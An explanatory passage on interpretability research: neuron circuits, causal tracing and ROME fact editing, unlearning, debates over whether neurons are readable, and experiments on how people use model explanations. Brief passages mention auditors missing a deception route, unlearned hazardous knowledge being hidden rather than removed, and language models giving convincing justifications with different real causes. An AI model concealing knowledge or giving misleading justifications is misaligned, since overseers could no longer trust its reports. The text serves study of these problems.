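They first tested this choice on the subject–verb agreement task that Marks and colleagues had used. The task has four kinds of sentence opening, from simple ones like "The parents", which needs "are", to ones where another noun follows the subject, such as "The secretaries near the cars". Each opening is paired with one whose subject differs in number. For each kind, Arora and colleagues used 300 pairs to estimate how much each neuron contributed to the model's preference for the right verb over the wrong one. They kept the highest-scoring neurons, fixed the rest at their average activations, and measured performance on 40 new pairs. With about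 200 neurons, both faithfulness and circuit completeness were nearly perfect.

Arora and colleagues identify two reasons why neurons looked much worse than learned features in earlier comparisons. First, researchers had often measured the output of an MLP block, which mixes the contributions of all its neurons. Measuring each neuron's activation before the mixing made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Second, the usual method of estimating a neuron's effect was noisy. Arora and colleagues replaced it with one that treats the curved functions in the network as straight lines for the input under study, and this closed the remaining gap.

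Neurons also have the advantage of leaving no error term. Learned features only approximate what the model computes, but neuron activations are part of the computation itself, so a complete set of neurons reproduces the MLP blocks exactly. Arora and colleagues use approximations, with attention patterns held fixed, to decide which neurons matter, but they then test the chosen neurons in the original model. A graph of neurons still doesn't explain why the model attended to one word and not another.

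A small set of neurons can also have many connections. Starting from the 1,000 most important neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

For the capitals, the researchers wrote 50 questions and used the chat-trained version of Llama. On the Dallas question, 257 neurons passed their threshold for influence. They read automatically generated descriptions of those neurons and picked out 23 neurons that seemed meaningful. These fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Haiku: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Steering any group except "state" changed the model's top answer, and suppressing "Texas" again produced the capitals of other states.

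Finding the same steps in a different company's model, with different units, makes it more likely that the steps are real and not a product of the transcoder. But Arora and colleagues already knew which groups to look for when they chose the 23 neurons, and some of the labels fit only loosely. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and the description of one of the three "say Austin" neurons is about words ending in "un". The six groups also leave out the other 234 neurons.

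Neuron 8,079 in layer 23, which responds to the word "is" in sentences about state capitals, was the most influential in the "say a capital" group. Arora and colleagues varied its activation from zero to twice the normal level on all 50 questions, not only the one about Dallas. In most of them, varying this one neuron could change the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas".

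### Finding a fact and changing it

Developers may want to correct a fact without retraining the whole model. If a trace showed where the model stores the fact, they could presumably change the weights there. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) developed methods for both steps in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*.

The researchers' method for finding a fact is called causal tracing. They run the model three times on a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model completes with "Seattle". On the first run, they record every internal state. On the second, they add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" much less likely. On the third, they add the same noise but restore one of the recorded states, at one layer and one token. Suppose the probability of "Seattle" is 80% at first, 5% with the noise and 35% after the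 restoration. Restoring that one state recovered 30 of the 75 percentage points lost to the noise.

In GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the noise reduced the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 points. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. MLP blocks accounted for most of the effect at that token. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers store facts, which the model retrieves when it reaches the end of a name.

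Their editing method, ROME (short for Rank-One Model Editing), changes one weight matrix W in one of these blocks. It treats the matrix as a lookup table that converts a key k, the pattern of neuron activations for the subject, into a value that the block adds to the shared channel. The researchers calculate a value v that would make the model give the new answer, and update the matrix:

$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k)^{\top}k}$$

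The edit uses the matrix C, which describes how keys usually vary, to limit damage to other facts. Multiplying the new matrix by k gives exactly v. Any other key receives a share of the change that depends on how much it resembles k. In the simplest case, where C has no effect and k is (1, 0), nothing changes for the key (0, 1), but the key (0.6, 0.8) receives 60% of the change. Editing a fact about the Space Needle can therefore affect facts about similar landmarks.

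Meng and colleagues tested ROME by inserting false facts, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The edited GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in practically every case, and in 96% of cases when they reworded the prompt. For similar subjects they had not edited, it gave the right answer the higher probability in 75% of cases, compared with 78% before the edits.

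This success is weak evidence that tracing had found where the facts were. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) measured the tracing effect for each fact at different layers of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and then tried to edit the fact at different layers. The size of the tracing effect at a layer was almost uncorrelated with the success of editing there. Some layers were good places to edit nearly any fact, so the choice of layer predicted success well, but the tracing result for a particular fact added almost nothing to the prediction.

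Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Tracing helped with only one goal, making the model give the right answer even with noise added to the subject. That goal is close to what causal tracing measures, and even there tracing explained only about 3% more of the variation in success.

The two papers' findings are compatible because causal tracing and editing test different things. Tracing finds a state that carries enough information to restore the old answer. An edit only has to add a signal strong enough to produce a new answer, and many layers can do that through the shared channel. Suppose layer 6 adds 5 points to "Seattle" when the subject is the Space Needle, and layer 10 adds nothing to any city. Causal tracing would correctly single out layer 6. But if a developer made layer 10 add 8 points to "Paris" for the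 same subject, the model would answer "Paris" even though layer 6 had not changed. The edit must come early enough for later layers to pass the signal on, which may be one reason some layers are suitable for editing most facts.

So Hase and colleagues' result shows that a successful edit doesn't prove that the middle layers carry the fact, though they may still carry it. The result also removes much of the practical reason for tracing each fact before editing it.

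### What an edit leaves behind

In the example with "Paris", the old fact is still in layer 6, and a question that bypassed the edit could retrieve it. Something similar might happen in the Dallas case if a developer changed the capital of Texas to Houston by editing the model's response to "Texas", because the direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin" would remain. *MQuAKE* (2023) showed a related weakness by testing edited models on questions that need several facts in sequence. The models usually repeated the new fact when asked about it directly, but mostly failed when it was one step towards another answer.

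Later work has shown that even direct questions can make edits look more successful than they are. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, found that editing methods with reported success rates of about 97% succeeded only 38.5% of the time under realistic conditions. The main cause of the gap was teacher forcing, a testing practice in which the tester feeds the model the correct answer token by token and checks only whether it predicts each next token. A real user doesn't supply the answer, so an early mistake can lead to more mistakes. The methods also failed badly when the researchers made 1,000 edits to the same model in sequence.

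Other research suggests that location can still matter when the aim is to remove a fact, not just override it. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, a 2025 conference paper, Guo, Syed and colleagues compared several ways of choosing which parts of a model to retrain. In one task, they tried to make models forget or change which sport an athlete plays. Some methods chose the parts with the largest measured effect on the output. The researchers' preferred method chose the MLP layers where the model looks up facts about the athlete, before other parts extract the sport. Edits to those layers held up better when the researchers changed the format of the question or tried to retrain the model on the lost facts.

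This does not contradict Hase and colleagues, who mainly measured whether the model gave the intended answer. But it suggests that knowing what a component contributes to the process is more useful than knowing how large its effect is, which was also the lesson of the lesioned microprocessor. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues, 2025) took a similar approach. It broke down what MLP neurons add to the shared channel into features, removed the features for an unwanted concept from the weights, and reported more precise and robust erasure than rival methods achieved.

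Removal is still hard to verify. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined published models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Where unlearning generalises, they liken its mechanism to a backdoor, a hidden response triggered by a particular kind of input. A developer could not tell from a fall in test scores alone whether a model had lost the knowledge or still contained it.

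### Several readable routes to one fact

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, November 2026), a study for Anthropic's fellowship programme, helps explain why a fact is hard to remove. Researchers have usually described a neuron by the text that activates it. Shone and Dunlap instead looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output, and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

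They found that it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. This is what critics of neuron-level tracing had expected, since a fact spread over many neurons might be unreadable in any one of them. But the neurons involved generally represent concepts related to the fact, and Shone and Dunlap conclude that the model recalls a fact through several paths that people can interpret. (They also argue that most neurons are easier to read than researchers had assumed.)

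The result fits Yavuz's finding that two groups of neurons that share no neurons could each change a model's answer. It is also consistent with the effect of suppressing neuron 8,079, which makes Llama name the state instead of its capital. This changes the kind of answer Llama gives, but it doesn't necessarily mean the model has lost the connection between Texas and Austin.

Someone who wants to change a fact can use readable paths to see which concepts are involved, but an edit that blocks one path may leave others open, and one neuron may serve several facts. In the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, Shone and Dunlap found a neuron that adds "John" both for John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of what activates this neuron does not mention "John". A developer who disabled the neuron to make the model forget the program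 might also weaken its recall of the Gospel author.

### How far a trace of one prompt reaches

An attribution graph by itself supports a hypothesis about one prompt. Its error nodes and attention patterns are specific to that prompt, and its connections are those of the replacement model. A neuron graph has no error nodes, but it also only estimates what mattered for one prompt. Neither graph shows what would happen if the prompt mentioned Houston, or asked for the largest city instead of the capital.

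An intervention in the original model supports a stronger claim. After the California test, it is reasonable to say that Haiku's answer to the Dallas question depends on features that represent the state, and that replacing them changes the answer as expected. The test does not show that this is Haiku's only route to the right answer, because the direct connections exist too. It also changes activations during only one run, so it doesn't show how to make a lasting change to the weights. Hase and colleagues' results suggest that the two kinds of change may not belong in the same place.

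A general rule needs evidence from many prompts. Lindsey and colleagues call their cases "existence proofs" and say they suspect similar mechanisms elsewhere but cannot guarantee them. The experiment with neuron 8,079 gives stronger evidence for a rule because it covers 50 questions, but the questions shared one format and the effect appeared in only a majority of them. Researchers cannot test every way of asking about a capital, as they could test the formula for modular addition on every possible sum.

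A useful next test would be for researchers to swap the state in questions about hundreds of towns and predict each answer in advance. The direct route might well be weaker for small towns that seldom appear in text near the name of the capital. If so, their answers should depend more on the state. Failed predictions could show where the rule stops applying.

A trace is weakest as evidence that something is absent. Missing the direct route in the Dallas case would have left the account of a harmless answer incomplete, but an auditor looking for deception could miss the route that produces it. Lindsey and colleagues say that when their method finds no problem, this should only very modestly reduce suspicion that a model is dangerous, because there is a significant chance that the method would have missed the problem.

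## Describing every neuron in a large language model

A trace identifies the neurons that mattered for one prompt, and researchers have to start again with the next. If they had a reliable description of every neuron in a model, they could reuse the descriptions in every trace. For years few of them tried, because so many neurons seemed to have several unrelated meanings. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons in large language models are readable after all. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and was one of Olah's co-authors on *Zoom In*, the paper that described the neuron for cat faces and car fronts.

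### One main job

Neurons in most current language models are slightly more complicated than the max(0, x) kind. Each one computes two weighted sums of its input x and multiplies them together, after passing the first through a function called SiLU that turns strongly negative numbers into almost nothing:

$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x)$$

The neuron then multiplies a fixed list of numbers, w, by its activation, a, and adds the result to the model's shared channel. When a is negative, the neuron subtracts a multiple of w. Cammarata calls the two signs "poles" and counts them separately.

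Cammarata bases his main estimate on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, though many of these also have related minor jobs. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Studies from 2023 found far fewer neurons interpretable. When Anthropic researchers rated the neurons of a small one-layer model from 0 to 14, the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. A project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

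These figures measure different things. The models and tools changed, and the unit changed from a whole neuron to each of its poles, positive and negative. A neuron with one job when positive and an unrelated job when negative is polysemantic by the old count, but has two clean poles under the new one. The result also depends on how weak an activation has to be before the analyst ignores it. Cammarata mentions a neuron for the *Titanic* that responds more weakly to other voyages and steam engines. He warns that the percentage varies with such choices and with what one accepts as "one thing", and says he included a number mainly because early readers felt lost without one.

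Cammarata attributes most of the remaining muddle to what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron starts responding to things related to those it already responds to, and then to things related to those. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then also to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself", where those two letters never appear together. Someone who saw only the first and last of these would call the neuron polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a Chinese news report on the essay, gives a longer chain from an image model. A neuron for yellow rapeseed flowers came to respond to other yellow things, then to round things, dogs in flower fields and eventually broccoli.

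As the broccoli example shows, a person can connect almost any two things with enough links, so a chain thought up afterwards is weak evidence that the combination isn't arbitrary. But the idea makes a testable prediction. In copies of the model saved during training, "diy" should appear in the neuron's responses before "do it yourself". Cammarata writes that he has watched neurons grow in this way and that the pattern held everywhere he looked. A stricter test would be to give the same analysts random pairs of topics and see how often they find an equally convincing chain.

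Cammarata also reinterprets the two examples from *Zoom In* that persuaded many researchers, himself included, that networks pack unrelated things into single neurons. In his account, the neuron for cats and cars responds to V shapes, including flames, jets of water from fireboats, and the pointed faces of foxes. Round shapes reduce its activation. The earlier method generated images that would excite the neuron as much as possible, and those images contained whiskers and fur because the training set was full of cats and dogs. The "dog" neurons that seemed to hide a car signal respond to symmetrical things that face the camera.

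Cammarata blames architectural faults for much of the difficulty in interpreting InceptionV1's later layers. With ordinary improvements to the design, and the same size and training data, he finds 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions represented broader categories, such as many kinds of car, rather than combinations of unrelated things. The toy network with its pentagon of features would lead one to expect such combinations, but its five features were unrelated, so it had no broader category to use. Both results could be right, and language models could contain both broad categories and combinations of unrelated features.

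### What the companion paper tested

The essay is, by its own description, a working hypothesis. Most of the measurements for language models are in a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026). The paper studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many small MLP blocks called experts and a router chooses a few of them for each token.

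They first ablated the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on every token, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%. A loss of 2, for instance, would have risen to 2.058, and the typical probability that the model gave to the correct next token would have fallen from 13.5% to 12.8%. So the model's predictions depend mostly on a small minority of activations at any one token. That minority changes from token to token, so the result doesn't mean that 92% of the model could be deleted. The strong activations are few enough to be worth describing, but the test involved no descriptions, so it doesn't show whether anyone can describe them.

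Tigges and colleagues then asked what each neuron does. They traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, and grouped the results into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. For example, one neuron for Colorado also has a rare mode for tornadoes. The researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

Finally, AI agents wrote a description of each neuron under study, and another language model used the descriptions in three tests.

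In the detection test, the judge model used the description to decide whether a neuron would fire in a given passage, and it was right 95% of the time when the comparison passages were random text. Random text is an easy comparison. If a neuron fired only on passages about the *Titanic*, the description "ships" would separate those passages from random ones almost perfectly, although it would be wrong about every other ship. Even with 95% accuracy, most of the passages the judge flags could be wrong if the neuron rarely fires. If a neuron fires in one passage in a thousand, and the judge is right about 95% of passages of either kind, then in a million passages it would correctly flag 950 and wrongly flag 49,950, so only about 2% of its flags would be correct.

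The simulation test is harder to pass. The judge predicted the neuron's activation token by token, in the range where it fires strongly, and the researchers measured how much of the damage from ablating the neuron these predictions undid. They undid 73% of what the best possible simulation could. For example, if ablation raised the loss by 10 units and the best possible simulation could lower it by 8, the predictions would lower it by about 5.8. This links the description to something the model uses. But the test measured the loss for single neurons, so it doesn't show what would happen if descriptions replaced thousands of neurons at once. The errors might cancel out or build up from layer to layer.

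Text synthesis goes the other way, from description to input. Passages written from the descriptions activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. The descriptions therefore predicted activations on text that nobody had used to write them, which is what Ayonrinde and Jaburi mean by fruitfulness. This test can still miss gaps in a description. Someone who knew only that a neuron responds to "diy" could fill a passage with it and get a record activation without finding out that the neuron also responds to "do it yourself".

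Shone and Dunlap, whose study found the neuron that adds "John" for two unrelated facts, also examined what neurons output. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron that fires for a password cracker in one prompt and a Gospel in another doesn't count toward that figure, because it adds only one concept each time. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, so a description of what it adds need not change with the layer that reads it. Someone tracing a single prompt would therefore usually need only one of the many relations that a connection between two polysemantic neurons can represent. These findings don't make it any safer to switch off a polysemantic neuron permanently.

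Research from outside Goodfire and Anthropic's fellowship programme also supports the case for neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that many features in transcoders, which are networks trained to replace MLP blocks, match individual neurons, and that the strongest neuron activations are about as interpretable as transcoder features. The features that didn't match a neuron varied with the random starting point of the transcoder's training, but they represented many further concepts that people can interpret. Describing every neuron might therefore leave out concepts that no single neuron represents.

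### Untrained networks and a dead salmon

A high score for descriptions means little until we know what score the same procedure gives when there is nothing to find. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain whose activity predicted the emotional content, because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number.

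*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects similar failures in AI research and adds some of its own. In one experiment, the researchers averaged the activations of BERT, an older language model, over each of 1,000 sentences from film reviews. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from these averages whether the review was favourable. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing. But when the researchers repeated this on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, the probe results for the trained model were not statistically distinguishable from those for the random copies at any layer, although the later layers showed a trend in the trained model's favour.

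The comparison uses a simple formula. If T is the score on the trained model and the researchers analyse B random ones, then

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random models that score at least } T}{B + 1}$$

If 9 of 100 random copies do at least as well, p is 10/101, or about 0.1, which most scientists would not consider statistically significant.

A probe can learn to tell "wonderful" from "dreadful" even in an untrained network, because the two words produce different activations when the weights are random. Its success then reflects information in the text, not anything the network has learned. Training did improve the results for other abilities. When the researchers tried to read the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M, the last layers of the trained model gave clearly better results than the same layers with random weights.

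Neither experiment tested descriptions of neurons, but *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports a similar test. It used sparse autoencoders trained on Pythia models with random weights, and an automated method to describe their features and score the descriptions. In many settings, the scores were similar to those from trained models. The detection test on neurons could have the same weakness, since a neuron with random weights will also respond to some words more than others, and a good description could identify those words. The simulation test is much less vulnerable to this problem. An untrained network can hardly predict text at all, so ablating one of its neurons does no damage that simulating the neuron from its description could repair.

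A random-direction baseline tests whether neurons are special. A random direction mixes many neurons in arbitrary proportions. If researchers could describe such mixtures as well as they describe neurons, the descriptions might still be true, but they would give no reason to prefer neurons as the units. Tigges and colleagues include baselines of this kind in their analysis of what neurons do. The relevant evidence for their claim that neurons are "meaningful units of computation" is how much better neurons do than random directions, which neither the 95% nor the 73% figure measures.

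The choice of text matters too. In a LessWrong reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) welcomes the work at Goodfire but asks which prompts and documents it used. Because people want interpretability largely for cases where models do unexpected things in unfamiliar situations, the reply proposes testing descriptions on new patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt, on gibberish, on strings known to make models behave strangely and on malicious prompts. It also suggests checking whether an explanation tells us more about what the model will do than the prompt alone does. Many labels would do poorly on that test. Learning that the *Titanic* neuron fired adds almost nothing if the passage is about the *Titanic*, though it might be very informative if the passage is about a bank merger.

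### Seventy-nine hours for one token

The 92.2% figure comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Goodfire, tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Goodfire's researchers had fixed the share of neurons kept and measured the loss. The reply instead fixed the rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token. In all four families of dense models, which have no experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. Across Google's Gemma 3 models, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

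Reading 286,000 labels at one label a second, with no breaks, takes 79 hours, or about ten working days. Those labels cover one token, which may be part of a word.

| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Growth in size | Neurons needed per token | Hours to read at one a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 100× | 14,000 to 286,000 | 4 to 79 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 23× | 31,000 to 187,000 | 9 to 52 |
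| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 7× | 45,000 to 105,000 | 13 to 29 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 4× | 121,000 to 170,000 | 34 to 47 |

inneratom-ai also found that Goodfire's figure looks less impressive on a fuller count. The model has a shared expert that runs on every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it intact. Once it counts, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons, not 7.8%. If the neurons all compete in one ranking, the model needs 12%.

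The reply also gives a reason to doubt how selective the expert neurons are. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons seemed to respond to few kinds of token, but only among the tokens the router had sent them. When inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead, the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore comes from sorting the tokens beforehand. This may not apply to the model Goodfire tested, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

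The reply counts neurons without trying to interpret any, so despite its title, it doesn't show that they are unreadable. A model could need 286,000 neurons for each token, and every one could still have a clear, accurate label. inneratom-ai has announced a separate labelling study to test the 90% claim.

The count is also higher than most questions require. It includes everything that affects the model's predictions, even the probabilities of words unrelated to the question. Neurons are also ranked by how strongly they fire rather than by how much they affect a particular choice. A narrower question needs far fewer neurons. Arora and colleagues found 257 influential neurons when they traced a model's answer about the capital of Texas, and their descriptions would take about four minutes to read.

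### From labelled parts to an explained whole

Even perfect labels don't determine what a network does, because its output also depends on its connections. In the toy loan model, the labels "income above 30" for unit 1 and "debt above 10" for unit 2 are exactly right. The refused applicant scores 10 on the first and 15 on the second. Suppose another bank's model has the same two units, but a connection halves the output of unit 2 before the comparison. That model gets 10 and 7.5 and approves her, even though its labels are identical.

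A description of the whole has to include how the parts affect one another, and there are many more connections than parts. Arora and colleagues started from a circuit of 1,000 neurons, which needed about 100,000 connections for one point of grammar. Going through them at one a second would take about 28 hours. The traces of earlier and later neurons in Tigges and colleagues' paper provide some of this information for each neuron, and are more useful here than a list of the texts that make it fire. Labels for MLP neurons also don't describe the attention heads, which control what information reaches those neurons from the rest of the text.

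Even knowing all the parts and connections may not be enough to explain a system. Jonas and Kording knew the microprocessor's transistors and wiring exactly, which is better than having labels with 95% accuracy, and their analyses still missed the adder. The formula for modular addition describes what hundreds of neurons do jointly, so no one could have found it by examining a single neuron.

Good labels can make it easier to discover the steps a model takes to reach an answer. Using the labels "Texas" and "say a capital", researchers could guess the two steps from Dallas to Austin, then test the guess by swapping the state. A fully labelled model could be tested in a similar way, by giving people or agents the labels and connections, but not the model, and asking them to predict what it will do on new prompts and after specific interventions. Their predictions would have to be more accurate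 than those of someone who had seen only the prompts. Labelling individual neurons well doesn't show that a fully labelled model would pass this test.

### Explanations that grow with the model

A sceptic could accept all the labels and still object that a faithful explanation of a system gets more complex as the system does, until it is too complex to be useful. Christopher Potts, who works on interpretability at Stanford, often meets this objection. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), he replies that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built. He argues that they should therefore be a good deal easier to understand than living things, and that biologists don't seem discouraged by their harder task.

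The microprocessor weakens this reply, because it too is closed, deterministic and designed by people, and full access to it was not enough to explain it. People also didn't design the part of a language model that needs explaining, since training set the weights. The comparison with biology is better, though perhaps not quite in the way Potts intends. Biologists explain how a kidney filters blood or how a nerve fires, and leave out nearly everything else. They have never explained an organism by listing what every molecule is doing.

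In the Gemma figures, the number of neurons needed for one token increased about 20-fold as the model grew 100-fold. The list of neurons grew more slowly than the model, but even the smallest model's list was too long for a person to follow. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites studies suggesting that people can mentally simulate only systems with a handful of interacting components. If a faithful explanation had to include every neuron that affects the prediction, the sceptic would be right.

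But such a list can be far longer than the shortest good explanation, as the one-line formula for modular addition showed. Language models probably won't reduce to anything so short, because much of what they have learned is a huge number of separate facts with no formula behind them. A full account would have to grow with what the model has learned. Someone who asks why the model refused a particular request needs only the few parts that made the difference and a way of finding them. The argument is therefore strong against explaining a whole model, but much weaker against answering one question about it if the answer involves few parts. Published circuits don't show how often answers involve few parts, because researchers tend to publish their successes.

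AI agents make the reading time matter less. If each label is 20 tokens long, the labels for one token in the largest Gemma come to 5.7 million tokens, which is a lot to read for every token of an answer but not impossible. An agent can also search the labels for relevant ones. Shone and Dunlap used either an agent based on Anthropic's Claude or a simple similarity search to choose neurons by the passages that activate them, their automatic descriptions and what they add to the output. Cammarata expects agents to run large numbers of experiments on neurons and circuits.

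The person then gets the agent's summary, which can be wrong even if the labels are correct. Language models can produce convincing justifications for predictions that have quite different causes. Someone who takes the summary on trust is relying on a second system they can't follow to explain the first. On the epistemic view, explaining requires that somebody understands, so it is doubtful that the agent has explained anything to them. They are better off if the summary includes a prediction they can check. For example, a person who is told that replacing "Texas" with "California" will make the model answer "Sacramento" can test that without reading the labels.

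For some purposes, nobody needs to understand the summary. Shone and Dunlap used the chosen neurons to detect harmful text. This generally worked better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A developer who has such examples would do better to train a classifier, so neurons are more attractive when nobody has collected any. The same study found that the neurons can help auditors look for hidden behaviour, and that using them to steer models worked about as well as methods that need training.

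## Explanations shown to people: apartment prices and chess

Researchers can test whether an explanation helps people decide by giving it to some people and not to others, then comparing their decisions. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues did this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018; final version 2021). They ran four experiments with 3,800 people, using a model simple enough to explain completely.

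Participants estimated the selling prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York. The simpler of the two models that helped them used only two facts about each apartment:

$$\text{price} = 350{,}000 \times \text{bathrooms} + 1{,}000 \times \text{square feet} - 260{,}000$$

For an apartment with one bathroom and 750 square feet, the formula gives \$840,000, and the apartment sold for \$849,000. The formula describes the model completely, with no error term or unlabelled parts, and anyone with a calculator can check it. Any trace of a language model is far less complete and far harder to check.

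### Seeing the whole formula

For the first experiment, the researchers recruited 1,250 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and randomly assigned them to five groups of about 250. Two groups had help from the model above, but only one of them could see its coefficients, the fixed amounts in the formula. Another two groups had help from a model that also used bedrooms, total rooms, days on the market, the maintenance fee, and the distances to the subway and to a school. Again, only one of the two could see the coefficients. The fifth group had no model.

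The researchers built the larger model so that its predictions, rounded to the nearest \$100,000, matched the smaller model's for nearly every apartment. All participants also saw all eight facts about each apartment. Any difference between the groups given a model therefore came from how the researchers presented the model.

After practising on ten apartments and learning their real prices, participants moved on to twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price. The first ten had ordinary layouts, and the average results for those were:

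| What participants saw | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Distance of own estimate from the model's | Error in own estimate of the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two facts, coefficients visible | \$132,000 | \$155,000 | \$233,000 |
| Two facts, coefficients hidden | \$206,000 | \$144,000 | \$232,000 |
| Eight facts, coefficients visible | \$261,000 | \$164,000 | \$248,000 |
| Eight facts, coefficients hidden | \$239,000 | \$151,000 | \$234,000 |
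| No model | – | – | \$331,000 |

People who could see the two-fact formula were by far the best at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed their model's predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-fact model with its coefficients hidden, and their own estimates were no more accurate. Having any model made people's estimates much more accurate. But copying the model's rounded predictions for these ten apartments would have given an average error of about \$165,000, so all four groups lost accuracy by adjusting them.

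The group that saw all eight coefficients did worst on all three measures. Their description of the model was as exact as the shorter one, yet on average they guessed its output less accurately than people who saw no coefficients. The researchers had not planned to test this and noticed it only after the experiment. The loss of accuracy on prices was also small, at most about \$16,000 when the average apartment cost \$1.2 million.

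### Three bathrooms in 726 square feet

The last two apartments had odd layouts that exposed a flaw in the models. One was an invented apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula would price it at \$816,000 with one bathroom, but each extra bathroom adds \$350,000 even though the apartment gets no bigger, so it predicts \$1,516,000. The apartment has no true price, but the researchers were confident that this was far too high.

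The four groups with a model gave average estimates ranging from \$1.25 million to \$1.48 million. People who could see the coefficients stayed closer to the bad prediction than people who couldn't. The researchers had expected the opposite, since someone who knows how a model works should be better at spotting its mistakes.

The other apartment was real. It had one bedroom, two bathrooms and 750 square feet, and it sold for \$649,000, while the two-fact formula put it at \$1,190,000. People without a model priced it more accurately than people with one, and among those with one, people who saw the coefficients were less accurate. (The groups did not differ significantly in how far they departed from the model's figure.)

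A second experiment, with 750 new participants, divided the prices by ten in case people were simply unfamiliar with New York, and the results were much the same. In the third, 1,000 people estimated all twelve prices before they met the model, then revised their estimates. This allowed the researchers to calculate the weight of advice, which is how far people move towards a suggestion:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|u_2 - u_1|}{|m - u_1|}$$

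Here m is the model's prediction, and u₁ and u₂ are the person's first and final estimates. Someone who starts at \$1 million, sees a prediction of \$1.5 million and settles on \$1.2 million has a weight of advice of 0.4. Weight of advice did not differ significantly between people who saw the two-fact formula and people who had the eight-fact model with its coefficients hidden. Relabelling that eight-fact model as a "Human Expert" made no significant difference either. In this experiment, people who saw the coefficients were no worse at correcting the model's large errors.

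Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons for the change. The first is information overload: with so many numbers on the screen, people may not have noticed the strange layout, whereas pricing the apartment themselves first made them look at it. The second is anchoring, the tendency to stay near a number already in view. In the first two experiments, people could see their own guess at the model's output while they estimated the price. Those who knew the formula guessed high, while those who didn't wrongly assumed that the model would adjust for the odd layout, so they guessed lower and had a better anchor for their estimate.

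The fourth experiment separated the two explanations. Its 800 participants never guessed the model's output, so no such anchor was on the screen. Everyone had the two-fact model, and half of them saw a warning when an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. There were two such apartments, both with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The average estimates were:

| Apartment | Model's prediction | Visible, no warning | Hidden, no warning | Visible, warning | Hidden, warning |
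|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 726 square feet | \$1.5 million | \$1.43 million | \$1.32 million | \$1.27 million | \$1.27 million |
| 350 square feet | \$1.1 million | \$1.03 million | \$0.92 million | \$0.89 million | \$0.84 million |

Without the warning, people who saw the coefficients still stayed closer to the bad predictions, so anchoring on their own guesses can't be the whole explanation. With the warning, the difference was no longer significant, which fits overload but doesn't prove it. The warning also asked participants to take the unusual layout into account, and that instruction might have closed the gap whatever its cause. The researchers did not record what people looked at or how they reasoned.

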